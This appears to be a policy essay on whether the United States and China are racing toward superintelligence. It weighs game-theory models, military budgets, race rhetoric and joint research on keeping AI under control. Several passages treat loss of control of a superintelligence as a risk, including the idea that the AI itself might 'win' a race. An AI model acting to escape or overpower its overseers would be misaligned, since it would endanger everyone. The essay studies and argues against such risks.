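Rivals could also cooperate on research into keeping AI systems under control, which could help even if the race continued. Suppose two countries are equally likely to build superintelligence first, and that one would have a 90 per cent chance of keeping control of it and the other a 50 per cent chance. The winner then has a 70 per cent chance of keeping control. If the more careful country shares what it knows and the other uses it to raise its own chance to 90 per cent, the overall chance also rises to 90 per cent. The whole gain comes from the cases in which the rival wins, when the more careful country would have no other way to protect itself.

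Rendall and colleagues argue that joint safety research might succeed even if every other measure fails, because no state benefits when its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Each state therefore has a reason to share a solution even if it gets nothing in return. They add that sharing would signal a wish to avoid a race. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) makes a similar case about nuclear dangers, arguing that cooperation can improve American security even during wider competition with Russia and China. But CNA thought the near-term prospects for cooperation were dim because of how both countries had behaved.

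A government might accept this reasoning and still refuse if it thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as losing control, because it would then gain nothing by making that victory safer. It will also refuse if it expects the research to help its rival win.

The worry about helping a rival is reasonable, because some safety methods also make AI more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give more answers like the ones rated highly. This makes the model less likely to cause harm but also more useful, including to armies, which want software that follows instructions. How much a rival could learn depends on the topic, and Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas of research.

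| Area | Example of joint work | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much compute a training run used | Inspectors learn about a data centre's hardware or security |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | One side bends the rules to suit its own industry |
| Infrastructure | Building a shared computing centre for safety research | A partner uses it to develop harmful systems, or tampers with it |
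| Evaluation | Testing whether models give false or biased answers | If the tests cover dangerous abilities, they show a rival how to bring them out |

According to the paper, verification and protocols are the easier areas for rivals to cooperate on, though it doesn't rule out the other two. Evaluation is risky because testers look for ways to get the best performance out of a model. Telling a model to "think step by step", for example, greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their products. Two countries could avoid much of this risk by testing for bias together and keeping their tests of cyberattack skills private.

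Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. A method for controlling superintelligence might be much harder to separate from the system it controls. Their paper also assesses the risks of cooperation but not its benefits, so the safest topics may not be the most useful ones. Agreeing on what counts as an incident, for example, reveals little sensitive information but would not show anyone how to control a superintelligence.

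Joint research might also make governments complacent. Rendall and colleagues fear that apparent success in controlling AI could have the same effect as the long absence of nuclear war, which has led states to behave as if deterrence will never fail. In the trust dilemma, if two states hold back partly because they are afraid of losing control, research that reduces this fear makes building alone more attractive. Suppose both correctly believe that they would have a one in two chance of losing control, so neither builds. If joint research cuts that chance to one in ten and one state then builds, the danger rises from almost nothing to one in ten. But if that state would have built anyway, the research cuts the danger from one in two to one in ten.

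The objection therefore depends on whether fear is holding anyone back. If the current American administration is as unconcerned as Rendall and colleagues think, there is little caution in Washington for joint research to undermine. That would change if scientists convinced governments of the danger, because governments would then be holding back partly out of fear.

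## Whether the United States and China are in fact racing

Some researchers who study Chinese AI policy think the race is largely an American invention. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026), a book chapter quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that the idea that China is racing the United States to superintelligence, and to lasting dominance through it, "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) says that a race "needs at least two competitors trying to win". In The Wire China in 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke accepted that there is a race to AGI but argued that it is between American companies.

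This claim is about AGI and superintelligence, so even if it is right, the two countries' armed forces could still be competing hard over drones and targeting software.

### Who talks about a race

American fears of losing to China date from 2017, when China's State Council published its national AI plan. That year Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". The story comes from the New Yorker, and Transformer repeats it in an article based on *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors on how technology companies have used the idea of a race.

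Companies have used the argument that America is racing China for many purposes. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting facial recognition would make American firms fall behind Chinese ones. The defence suppliers Palantir and Scale AI warned about China while asking for a bigger Pentagon AI budget, and both won large contracts. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing a California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's comments on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including as a reason to relax copyright rules on training data.

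Anthropic and Nvidia agree that there is a race but disagree about how to win it, and each takes a position that suits its own interests. Anthropic wants tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China. Nvidia, which makes the chips, argues that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world".

People who stand to gain from warning about a race with China may still be right, and Transformer accepts that some of those who warn about China are sincere. But the amount of talk about a race in Washington is poor evidence of what Beijing is doing.

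Katja Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers, objects to the phrase "arms race" for a different reason. In a 2023 essay for TIME, she wrote that one side in a classic arms race could in theory get ahead and win, whereas with AI the winner may be the AI itself. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) accepts that people are going as fast as they can, but compares them to chess champions playing aggressively when there is no tournament. She questions whether going fast benefits them, which is compatible with a race being under way.

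### How belief in a race can start one

Katzke and Futerman's invented numbers for the trust dilemma show how talk could turn a false belief into a true one. Under them, a state should hold back as long as it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. Suppose Washington puts that chance at 50 per cent, so it holds back. If years of advertisements and congressional hearings then reduce its estimate to 10 per cent, just below one in nine, it builds, although nothing in China has changed. Beijing sees the American project, lowers its own estimate and builds too, and the people who warned of a race appear to have been right.

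In a prisoner's dilemma, each state builds regardless of what it believes about the other, so talk of a race doesn't change what either does. Anyone who says that such talk is dangerous is therefore assuming that each government would prefer that both hold back over building alone.

Talk of a race can also weaken the people who argue for restraint. In July 2025, a few days before a large AI conference opened in Shanghai, the White House published an AI Action Plan whose first line declares that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. A Chinese participant in Shanghai complained that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. Something similar happens in Washington, where critics accused Senator Bernie Sanders of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials when he appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for cooperation on AI regulation.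 The Bennett School's essay collection *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) also raises the worry that the arms-race framing could become self-fulfilling, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

The "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961 is the best-known case of a race based partly on a mistake. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have about 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave some of the highest estimates. John F. Kennedy used the gap against the Republicans in the 1960 presidential campaign. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. President Eisenhower doubted the gap existed,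 partly because of photographs from spy flights, but he could not publish them without revealing the flights.

By September 1961 satellite photographs had brought the American estimate of Soviet launchers down to between 10 and 25. The Soviet Union probably had about four, fewer than the United States had.

Kennedy's officials knew by 1961 that there was no missile gap, but after a campaign about American weakness, a small missile force would have been hard to defend politically. The administration expanded the force, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union then built so many that by about 1970 it had more land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States. The false estimate was only one cause of these buildups, since the Soviet retreat in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 gave Moscow its own reason to build.

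Rendall and colleagues compare today's lobbying with earlier cases in which groups that had privileged information, and something to gain from competitive policies, exaggerated foreign threats. A mistake about AI could be harder to correct than the mistaken belief in a missile gap. Satellite photographs could show how many missiles the Soviet Union had, but the dispute over AI is largely about what Beijing intends to do with data centres that would look much the same whatever its intentions.

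### Military spending

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre concluded that military AI fails Wallace's test because governments spend too little on it. He cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. In October 2025 he told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that the share was still roughly 1 per cent. He prefers to call the rivalry an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to whichever military learns to use the technology best.

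AI's small share of the military budget is weaker evidence against an arms race than it seems. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, less than 1 per cent of what the United States spent on the Second World War. Wallace's thresholds also apply to growth in total military spending, and the Pentagon has since asked for much more money.

The Pentagon requested $1.5 trillion for fiscal year 2027, 42 per cent more than the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that develops drones and other unmanned systems, rose about 240-fold, from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion.

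This figure greatly exaggerates the growth in military AI. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request, which the official put at $53.6 billion, brought "all unmanned efforts" under common oversight for the first time, so some of the increase probably comes from moving existing programmes under a new heading. Military Times' *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026) reports that the sum includes $16.9 billion to buy unmanned systems, $14.4 billion for defences against them and $13.5 billion for "contested logistics", which means supplying forces under attack. The item most clearly about AI, "collaborative autonomy" (machines that work together), gets $4.5 billion, which is 0.3 per cent of the Pentagon's total request. Other items must contain some AI too, but a cheap drone flown by a human pilot uses little of it.

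Congress may not provide the money. Breaking Defense (2026) reported in April that most of the autonomous warfare funding would have to come through reconciliation, a special procedure for passing budget bills, and DefenseScoop (2026) reported that $350 billion of the whole defence request depended on it. In mid-October Hegseth was still asking for about $50 billion of that for autonomous and robotic systems. Military Times treats this as separate from the $53.6 billion, but the April reports suggest that the two sums largely overlap. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026) reports that the House has backed only $60 billion in defence money through reconciliation, mostly for munitions and current conflicts, and that the Senate has not acted.

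Whether American spending grows fast enough to count as an arms race depends on how much Congress approves.

| What Congress approves | Total | Growth before inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the Pentagon asked for | $1.5 trillion | 42% |
| The regular budget plus the House's $60 billion | $1.21 trillion | 15% |
| The regular budget alone | $1.15 trillion | 9% |

The Senate's own bill would move nearly $69 billion of the one-off money into the regular budget, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. That would also mean growth of about 15 per cent, or about 12 per cent in real terms if inflation is 3 per cent. Wallace expected growth of more than 10 per cent in an arms race.

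Wallace also required the growth in spending to come from the rivalry and to happen on both sides. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists China first among adversaries that also include Russia, Iran and North Korea, and gives munitions shortages as another reason to spend more. China's announced defence budget has grown by about 7 per cent a year in recent years, which is more than Wallace considered normal but less than he expected in an arms race. Many outside analysts think China spends considerably more than it announces, but a higher level of spending does not by itself mean faster growth.

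On money alone, then, the United States may be about to meet Wallace's test, while China, on its own figures, does not.

### What the armed forces are preparing for

Plans and purchases give a better idea than budgets of whether the two armed forces are reacting to each other.

In January 2026 Hegseth announced a strategy to "accelerate America's military AI dominance" and make the armed forces "AI-first", as the Kroc Institute quotes it. He has since announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to start work by October 2027, which would buy drones and robots and direct their use. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, though it later fell out with Anthropic over how it could use the company's models. The contracts give the Pentagon access to frontier AI, but they are small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars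 that American companies are spending on data centres, and the companies would build their models without them.

Chinese military writers expect war to become "intelligentized", meaning that AI will be used throughout surveillance, command and weapons, much as computer networks are now. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon, and in 2022 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that China would speed up development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. Some Chinese scholars have written about a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions.

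*Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) examined 343 AI contracts that the Chinese armed forces and defence companies awarded in 2020, and estimated that the Chinese military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The AI was for purposes that included analysing intelligence, predicting when equipment would need repair, jamming enemy signals and guiding unmanned vehicles. The estimate for the Pentagon in the same period was $5 billion, but the Chinese figure comes from purchase contracts and the Pentagon's from research budgets, and neither includes secret work. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) found nearly 3,000 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. Many of the winners were universities and newer private firms outside the traditional defence industry, so China's military, like the Pentagon, depends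 partly on civilian suppliers.

There is also direct evidence that the United States has reacted to China. In 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced a Pentagon drone programme called Replicator as a way to overcome China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people. The autonomous warfare office later replaced Replicator. Arms races begin with this kind of reaction, although the Pentagon was responding to China's forces in general rather than to Chinese AI.

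The war in Ukraine has probably done as much as China to speed up the Pentagon's drone purchases. When the Pentagon presented its 2027 budget request, its acting comptroller said that drones were "rapidly reshaping the modern battlefield". The United States and China could both be buying drones because they have watched Ukraine and Russia use them, which would be parallel modernisation rather than a race.

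Ukraine and Russia are reacting to each other. When one side learns to jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, the other has reason to use fibre-optic cable or let software steer the last part of the flight. This rivalry is more immediate than anything between Washington and Beijing, because each side finds out within weeks whether a countermeasure works. But the AI involved is still limited. Scharre said in October 2025 that people remotely controlled most of the drones at the front, and that the drones were not really working together. Russia matters to the larger rivalry mainly because of its battlefield experience, since it has no frontier AI companies comparable to those in the United States or China.

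The US and Chinese armed forces are competing over AI, at least partly in response to each other. On the available evidence, this is a security dilemma that could become an arms race if Congress funds the Pentagon's plans and China sharply increases its own spending in response.

### Whether either government is racing to superintelligence

The evidence for a race to superintelligence is stronger on the American side than on the Chinese one, but even American policy is inconsistent.

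Biden administration officials privately told Axios that they had calculated every move to keep China from getting ahead in AI. President Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But the commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024 can only advise Congress, and private companies still build the leading American models. Some of Trump's advisers also rejected the idea behind the proposal. Sriram Krishnan called imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". To David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, winning meant the world running on American technology, which is a commercial goal.

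The American government has also let its rival buy some of what it would need in a race. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200, an advanced AI chip (Babic and Wong, 2026, *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*). Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. A government that took this view could still believe it was in a long contest with China. Allowing the sales would be much harder to explain if the government thought that superintelligence was a few years away and that the first country to build it would control the rest.

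Rendall and colleagues treat the chip sales as evidence that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. They also point out that neither country has imposed on AI the secrecy and technology controls that applied to nuclear weapons.

Yet the United States may not need a Manhattan Project. Its companies are already spending far more on AI than any government programme probably would, and the AI Action Plan tries to speed them up by removing regulations and helping them build data centres faster. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are probably right that the companies are mostly racing each other. But this would hardly reassure a Chinese planner, because if one of the companies built superintelligence, the American government could use it or take it over. China would then face the same danger as if the government had built it.

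Chinese policy shows much less sign of a drive for superintelligence. The government's main AI strategy, AI Plus, promotes the use of AI in factories, services and public administration, partly to help the economy cope with an ageing population. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The country's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so an official who uses it may only mean AI with many applications.

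Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close, and that there were no signs of a large state project to build it. According to Transformer, the government has also made no concerted attempt to bring the country's compute under central control. This is strong evidence that it is not rushing to build AGI, because Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips than American ones, and a government that was rushing would have good reason to pool them.

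China's companies also publish many of their best models for anyone to download, with the government's support. A state that expected superintelligence to give it power over its rivals would be unwise to let them have its best models for free. The openness may partly reflect that China is behind, since a country in that position loses less by publishing and can attract developers around the world. If a Chinese company took the lead and the government still let it publish, that would be stronger evidence that China is not racing to build superintelligence.

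The Chinese government's public position on governance also fits poorly with an all-out race. A 2024 Communist Party resolution called for a system to oversee AI security. In February 2025 leading Chinese AI institutions launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, and that summer Premier Li Qiang presented a plan for global AI governance. But statements about safety are easy to make, and China gains diplomatically by appearing more responsible than the United States. They would be stronger evidence against a race if the government delayed an important Chinese model on safety grounds.

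Some evidence does suggest a race. In its latest Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, China promised to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The wording is cautious, but it puts AGI in a national plan less than a year after Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote that China's leaders had yet to make it a priority. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a step towards superintelligence.

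Transformer plays these ambitions down by comparing the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. Zhipu is too small a company for this to be a good comparison. Alibaba said in 2025 that it would spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. This is well below what the largest American companies spend, but it is enough to pursue AGI seriously. Leading Chinese scientists also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who heads a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, doubts that larger language models will be enough and thinks AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world. If Chinese researchers were following his route, counting their chips would underestimate their ambition.

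Most of this evidence comes from public documents, and a secret project would not appear in them. A large secret project seems unlikely because it would need many chips, a lot of electricity and many skilled people, all of which are hard to conceal, but a small one is quite possible.

China may also change course because of what the United States does. Rhodium Group describes a "snowball effect" in which Washington takes stronger measures to hold back Chinese AI and Beijing looks for ways to pressure the United States in return, possibly over Taiwan. Rhodium argues that this could happen even if China does not want superintelligence, as long as Beijing believes that Washington means to keep China weak. However, the two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI, which suggests that neither has given up on restraint.

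### What would settle the question

Both sides of this argument can find supporting statistics. CEPA observes that AI has so many measures of success, and so little agreement about which ones matter, that people can support almost any story by choosing measures carefully. A few developments would be stronger evidence.

| What to look for | What a race would look like | What is happening |
|---|---|---|
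| Secrecy | Leading labs stop publishing and their scientists stop attending foreign conferences | Chinese companies still release many of their best models |
| State control | A government pools chips and directs the leading labs | Private companies lead in both countries |
| Crash spending | Military budgets grow by more than 10 per cent a year on both sides | The United States may reach this in 2027, while China reports about 7 per cent |
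| Trade | Each side refuses to sell the other what it needs for AI | The United States lets Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China |

State control would be the clearest sign of a race to superintelligence. Beijing might order Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek to hand over their best chips to a single laboratory. There is no obvious commercial reason to do this, and the companies' customers would notice. Crash spending would be better evidence of a military race, provided that the money went to systems designed to counter the other country's and continued for several years. Hegseth has described the $50 billion for autonomous systems as a one-time investment, so even if Congress approves it, the spending may not continue.

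It would also help to know what each country would do if the other stopped. If China abandoned frontier AI, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would probably go on competing almost as hard, because they would still be trying to beat each other, but the Pentagon would find it much harder to justify its drone plans. This is another reason to think that the military competition is closer to an arms race than the pursuit of superintelligence is, at least for now.

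Secrecy is harder to interpret than the other signs. A company may keep its methods secret to protect its profits, and a government may restrict its scientists' travel because it fears spies. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, which would fit either a race or ordinary caution. Secrecy can also provoke a rival. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging him to build one too.

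## Whether racing serves a state's own interest

A state can win an AI race and still be worse off than if there had been no race. Whether racing is in its interest depends on how it ranks the possible outcomes, which include losing to a rival and a disaster that harms everyone, and on how much its own choice changes the odds of each. Game theorists have modeled this decision since at least 2016. Their conclusions differ mostly because they start from different assumptions, and a disagreement can usually be traced to a specific one.

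### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early formal model of several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team decides once how careful to be. Care slows a team down, so it can improve its chance of finishing first by skimping on safety. In the model, adding teams and increasing the hostility between them both tend to increase the danger.

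*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's more surprising result, that knowing too much about a rival's progress makes a disaster more likely. If two teams know they are exactly level, either can take the lead by being slightly less careful, so both keep cutting safety until little care is left. If neither knows where the other stands, a small cut in safety only slightly improves a team's chance of winning, which may not be worth the risk.

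Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager took up this question in a 2024 study of how states invest in safety when they are unsure of each other's abilities. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, cite the study, among others, for the point that changing who knows what can promote cooperation. The effect presumably depends on what a government learns, since it can take its time if its rival is three years behind but will probably hurry if the gap is three weeks.

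### When acceleration pays

Abraham and colleagues at the research organisation RAND object that *Racing to the Precipice* leaves out what the competitors stand to gain. In their own model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated one that neglects precautions. Exactly one country will build AGI, and it receives *A* while the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates has a smaller chance, *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm, *c*, which covers misuse, loss of control and war.

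If the rival keeps to the baseline, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. That increase is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), and the expected cost of haste is *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than the cost, and a trust dilemma if the cost is larger. For example, if *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, the gain is 16. A country that estimates *c* at 10 will then accelerate, while one that estimates it at 20 will hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. The RAND report therefore does not find that the AGI race must be a prisoner's dilemma, despite its title.

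If the rival is already accelerating, a country in this model always does better to accelerate too, because it incurs *c* either way. Treating *c* as the same whether one country or both accelerate is a strong assumption, since two hasty projects could easily be more dangerous than one. Abraham and colleagues accept that allowing for this would change the game.

They also consider a version in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and both countries benefit from ordinary progress while they wait. Restraint is easier when AGI seems far off. With the figures above and *c* at 10, accelerating alone is worth 6 more than holding back in the round when AGI arrives. If each country has to choose one pace and keep to it, and AGI has a one in two chance of arriving in any round, steady development has to yield at least 6 more per round than acceleration to make up for this. If the chance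 is one in ten, about 0.7 more is enough. Researchers who warn that AGI is both dangerous and close may therefore be giving a government a reason to hold back and a reason to accelerate.

A second RAND author, Root (2026), is gloomier. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Adding sudden "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or the possibility of a first strike makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds dangers that accumulate for both countries.

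### The argument that it is a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman don't try to estimate the dangers, but argue that what people who want to race already believe implies that racing is self-defeating. These people believe that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care most about survival.

If a rival expected the project to leave it defenceless, it would have reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons it might not attack, and see a problem with each. The rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and there would be no need to race against it. The project might stay secret, but that is unlikely for something so large. Or the rival might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side would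 have time for safety. If the AI's abilities grew suddenly enough to overwhelm every other army, its developers would also have very little time to work out how to control it.

Katzke and Futerman conclude from this that each state would prefer mutual restraint to building alone. But the amount of trust needed for restraint can vary widely. In one of their examples, the United States is 90 per cent confident that it could control a superintelligence, and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as one that nobody controls. Building therefore carries a 10 per cent chance of the worst outcome and waiting a 20 per cent chance, so it builds. It would wait only if it were more than 90 per cent sure of Chinese restraint. With the invented payoffs that they use elsewhere in the paper, being more than 11 per cent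 sure of the other side's restraint would be enough.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, asks how likely disaster must be before restraint makes sense. It responds to Hunter Ash, who had argued online that nuclear deterrence is no guide to AGI. Ash wrote that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but that building AGI and "firing" it are the same action, so a country that waits cannot hit back. He concluded that deterrence could work only if the chance of doom were "well north of 50%".

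The essay assigns a value of zero to a world in which nobody builds, and assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good. Let *V* be the value of winning, *D* the badness of doom and *d* the chance that the winner loses control. If the rival holds back, a state gains by building only when (1 − *d*)*V* is greater than *dD*, that is, when *d* is below *V*/(*V* + *D*).

| How bad doom is, compared with how good winning is | Chance of doom above which the game is a trust dilemma |
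|---|---|
| Equally | 50% |
| 9 times | 10% |
| 99 times | 1% |

Ash's figure is therefore right only for someone who thinks human extinction is no worse than victory is good. One reader replied that victory could be that good, since the winner might shape the whole future according to its own values, but added that actual decision-makers don't reason that way.

Ash's other point is harder to answer. In the essay's model, a state that expects its rival to build does better by building too, unless doom is certain. The essay shows that two governments could have good reason to keep an agreement, but each would still need to know that the other was keeping it.

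### How bad a disaster would have to be

Roussel and colleagues allow for one state to be ahead and calculate how much worse than defeat a disaster must be for pausing to be in a state's interest. Their model has five main quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *W* | How much the winner gains over the loser, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (winner takes all) |
| *C* | The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1 |
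| *s* | The chance that the winner's system is safe: 1 if the winner paused, 0.85 if it raced |
| σ | Uncertainty about the technology, which makes it harder to predict who will win |
| *B* | The boost from racing against a state that pauses, equal to (1 − *s*)/σ |

A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *W* if its rival wins safely, and −*C* if the winner loses control. If *W* is 1, the loser of a safe race gets 0, and a *C* of 2 means that the drop from defeat to disaster is twice the drop from victory to defeat. A leader who thinks subjection to a rival is as bad as extinction has a *C* of 0. The physicist Arthur Compton would have had a very high *C*. Discussing the fear that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run that risk.

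Suppose the two states are equally advanced, σ is 0.1 and *s* is 0.85, so that *B* is 1.5. If both pause or both race, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to about 82 per cent.

Let *q* be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, which is one half for equal states. A state does better to pause, if its rival is pausing, when

*C* ≥ *qW*(1 − e^(−*B*))/(1 − *s*) − 1

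It does better to pause even against a rival that is racing when

*C* ≥ *qsW*(e^*B* − 1)/(1 − *s*) − 1

Much higher values of *C* are usually needed to meet the second condition, because pausing alone achieves so little. It lowers the chance of disaster only from 15 per cent to about 12, while the state's own chance of winning drops from 50 per cent to 18. For equal states, the formulas give these results:

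| *W* | σ | Racing is the only stable outcome | Trust decides | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | *C* below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | *C* below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |

Whether states face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma becomes a matter of degree. Equal states with a *C* of 1 are in a prisoner's dilemma if the winner takes all and σ is 0.1, but they are in a trust dilemma if either *W* falls to 0.7 or σ rises to 0.2.

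The trust a state needs also varies widely within the middle range. In the top row, a state with a *C* of 2 should pause only if it is at least 79 per cent sure that its rival will pause too, while a state with a *C* of 5 needs to be only about 20 per cent sure.

### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

If one state is well ahead, fear of disaster may restrain it but not its rival. If *W* stays at 1, *s* at 0.85 and σ at 0.1, and the leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning when both states make the same choice, then the leader pauses and the laggard races for values of *C* between about 1.0 and 3.7.

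Racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 10 per cent to 33. It gives up little by taking the risk, because it was likely to lose anyway. The leader remains the favourite even if it is careful. If it pauses while the laggard races, its chance of winning falls from 90 per cent to 67, but the chance of disaster falls from 15 per cent to about 5. Above 3.7 the laggard pauses too, and below 1.0 both race.

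Aschenbrenner claims that a healthy lead leaves room for safety. It does, but the leader's caution also gives the laggard a chance to catch up. If the United States is ahead, reassuring Beijing about American intentions may not stop China from racing, because a laggard in this position races even when it is certain the leader has paused.

Experiments offer some support for the idea that trailing makes competitors reckless. In a game described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two players play companies racing for a prize of 100. In each round, a safe move advances a company by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds, and every unsafe move raises the company's chance of losing everything at the end. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind led competitors to develop AI less safely.

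Each player can expect 59 points if both are always safe, and 68 multiplied by the chance of escaping ruin if both are always unsafe. Both therefore do worse when both are unsafe if the risk of ruin exceeds about 13 per cent. But a reckless company in this game ruins only itself, so the experiment provides some evidence of how people behave when they are behind, but little about whether the fear of a shared disaster would restrain them.

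### How far to trust these numbers

The thresholds are less exact than they look, because they depend on a 15 per cent risk from racing that Roussel and colleagues base loosely on surveys. They report that the median forecast of human extinction is often around 5 per cent, and that between 38 and 51 per cent of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes that bad. Neither figure is about the risk from racing in particular. If that risk is 5 per cent, the lower threshold for equal states in a winner-takes-all race with σ at 0.1 rises from 1.6 to 2.9, and the upper one falls from 8.9 to 5.2. The upper one falls because *s* also sets how much speed a state gains by racing, so in this model a less dangerous shortcut also saves less time.

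Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but this label is also questionable because somebody always wins in their formulas. A large σ makes the result closer to a coin toss, so σ is more like a measure of luck.

The "moratorium" has the same problem. When both states pause in the model, one of them still builds superintelligence and wins, so the pause is really slow and careful development. Suppose instead that pausing means stopping, so nobody wins if both states pause, and that a state that continues alone is certain to build superintelligence. Suppose also that each state values today's balance of power halfway between winning and losing. In a winner-takes-all race with a 15 per cent risk, a state then has reason to keep a mutual pause only if *C* is above about 2.3, instead of 1.6.

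Above 2.3, the outcome depends on trust, however high *C* is. A state that stops cannot win and does not make its rival's project any safer, so it always does better to race if its rival is racing. There is no longer a region in which both states pause whatever the other does. This is the same game as the forum essay's, on a different scale.

The result depends heavily on how much a state values today's balance. On a scale where victory is worth 1, a state that values the balance at 0.85 or more will keep a mutual pause that it trusts, even if its *C* is 0. Katzke and Futerman imagine a state that mainly wants to survive in much the same way. A state that resents the balance, or expects to decline, might value it at 0.2 and would then need a *C* above 4.3 to keep the pause. Much of the disagreement between people who see a prisoner's dilemma and people who see a trust dilemma may be about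 this value, which they seldom discuss.

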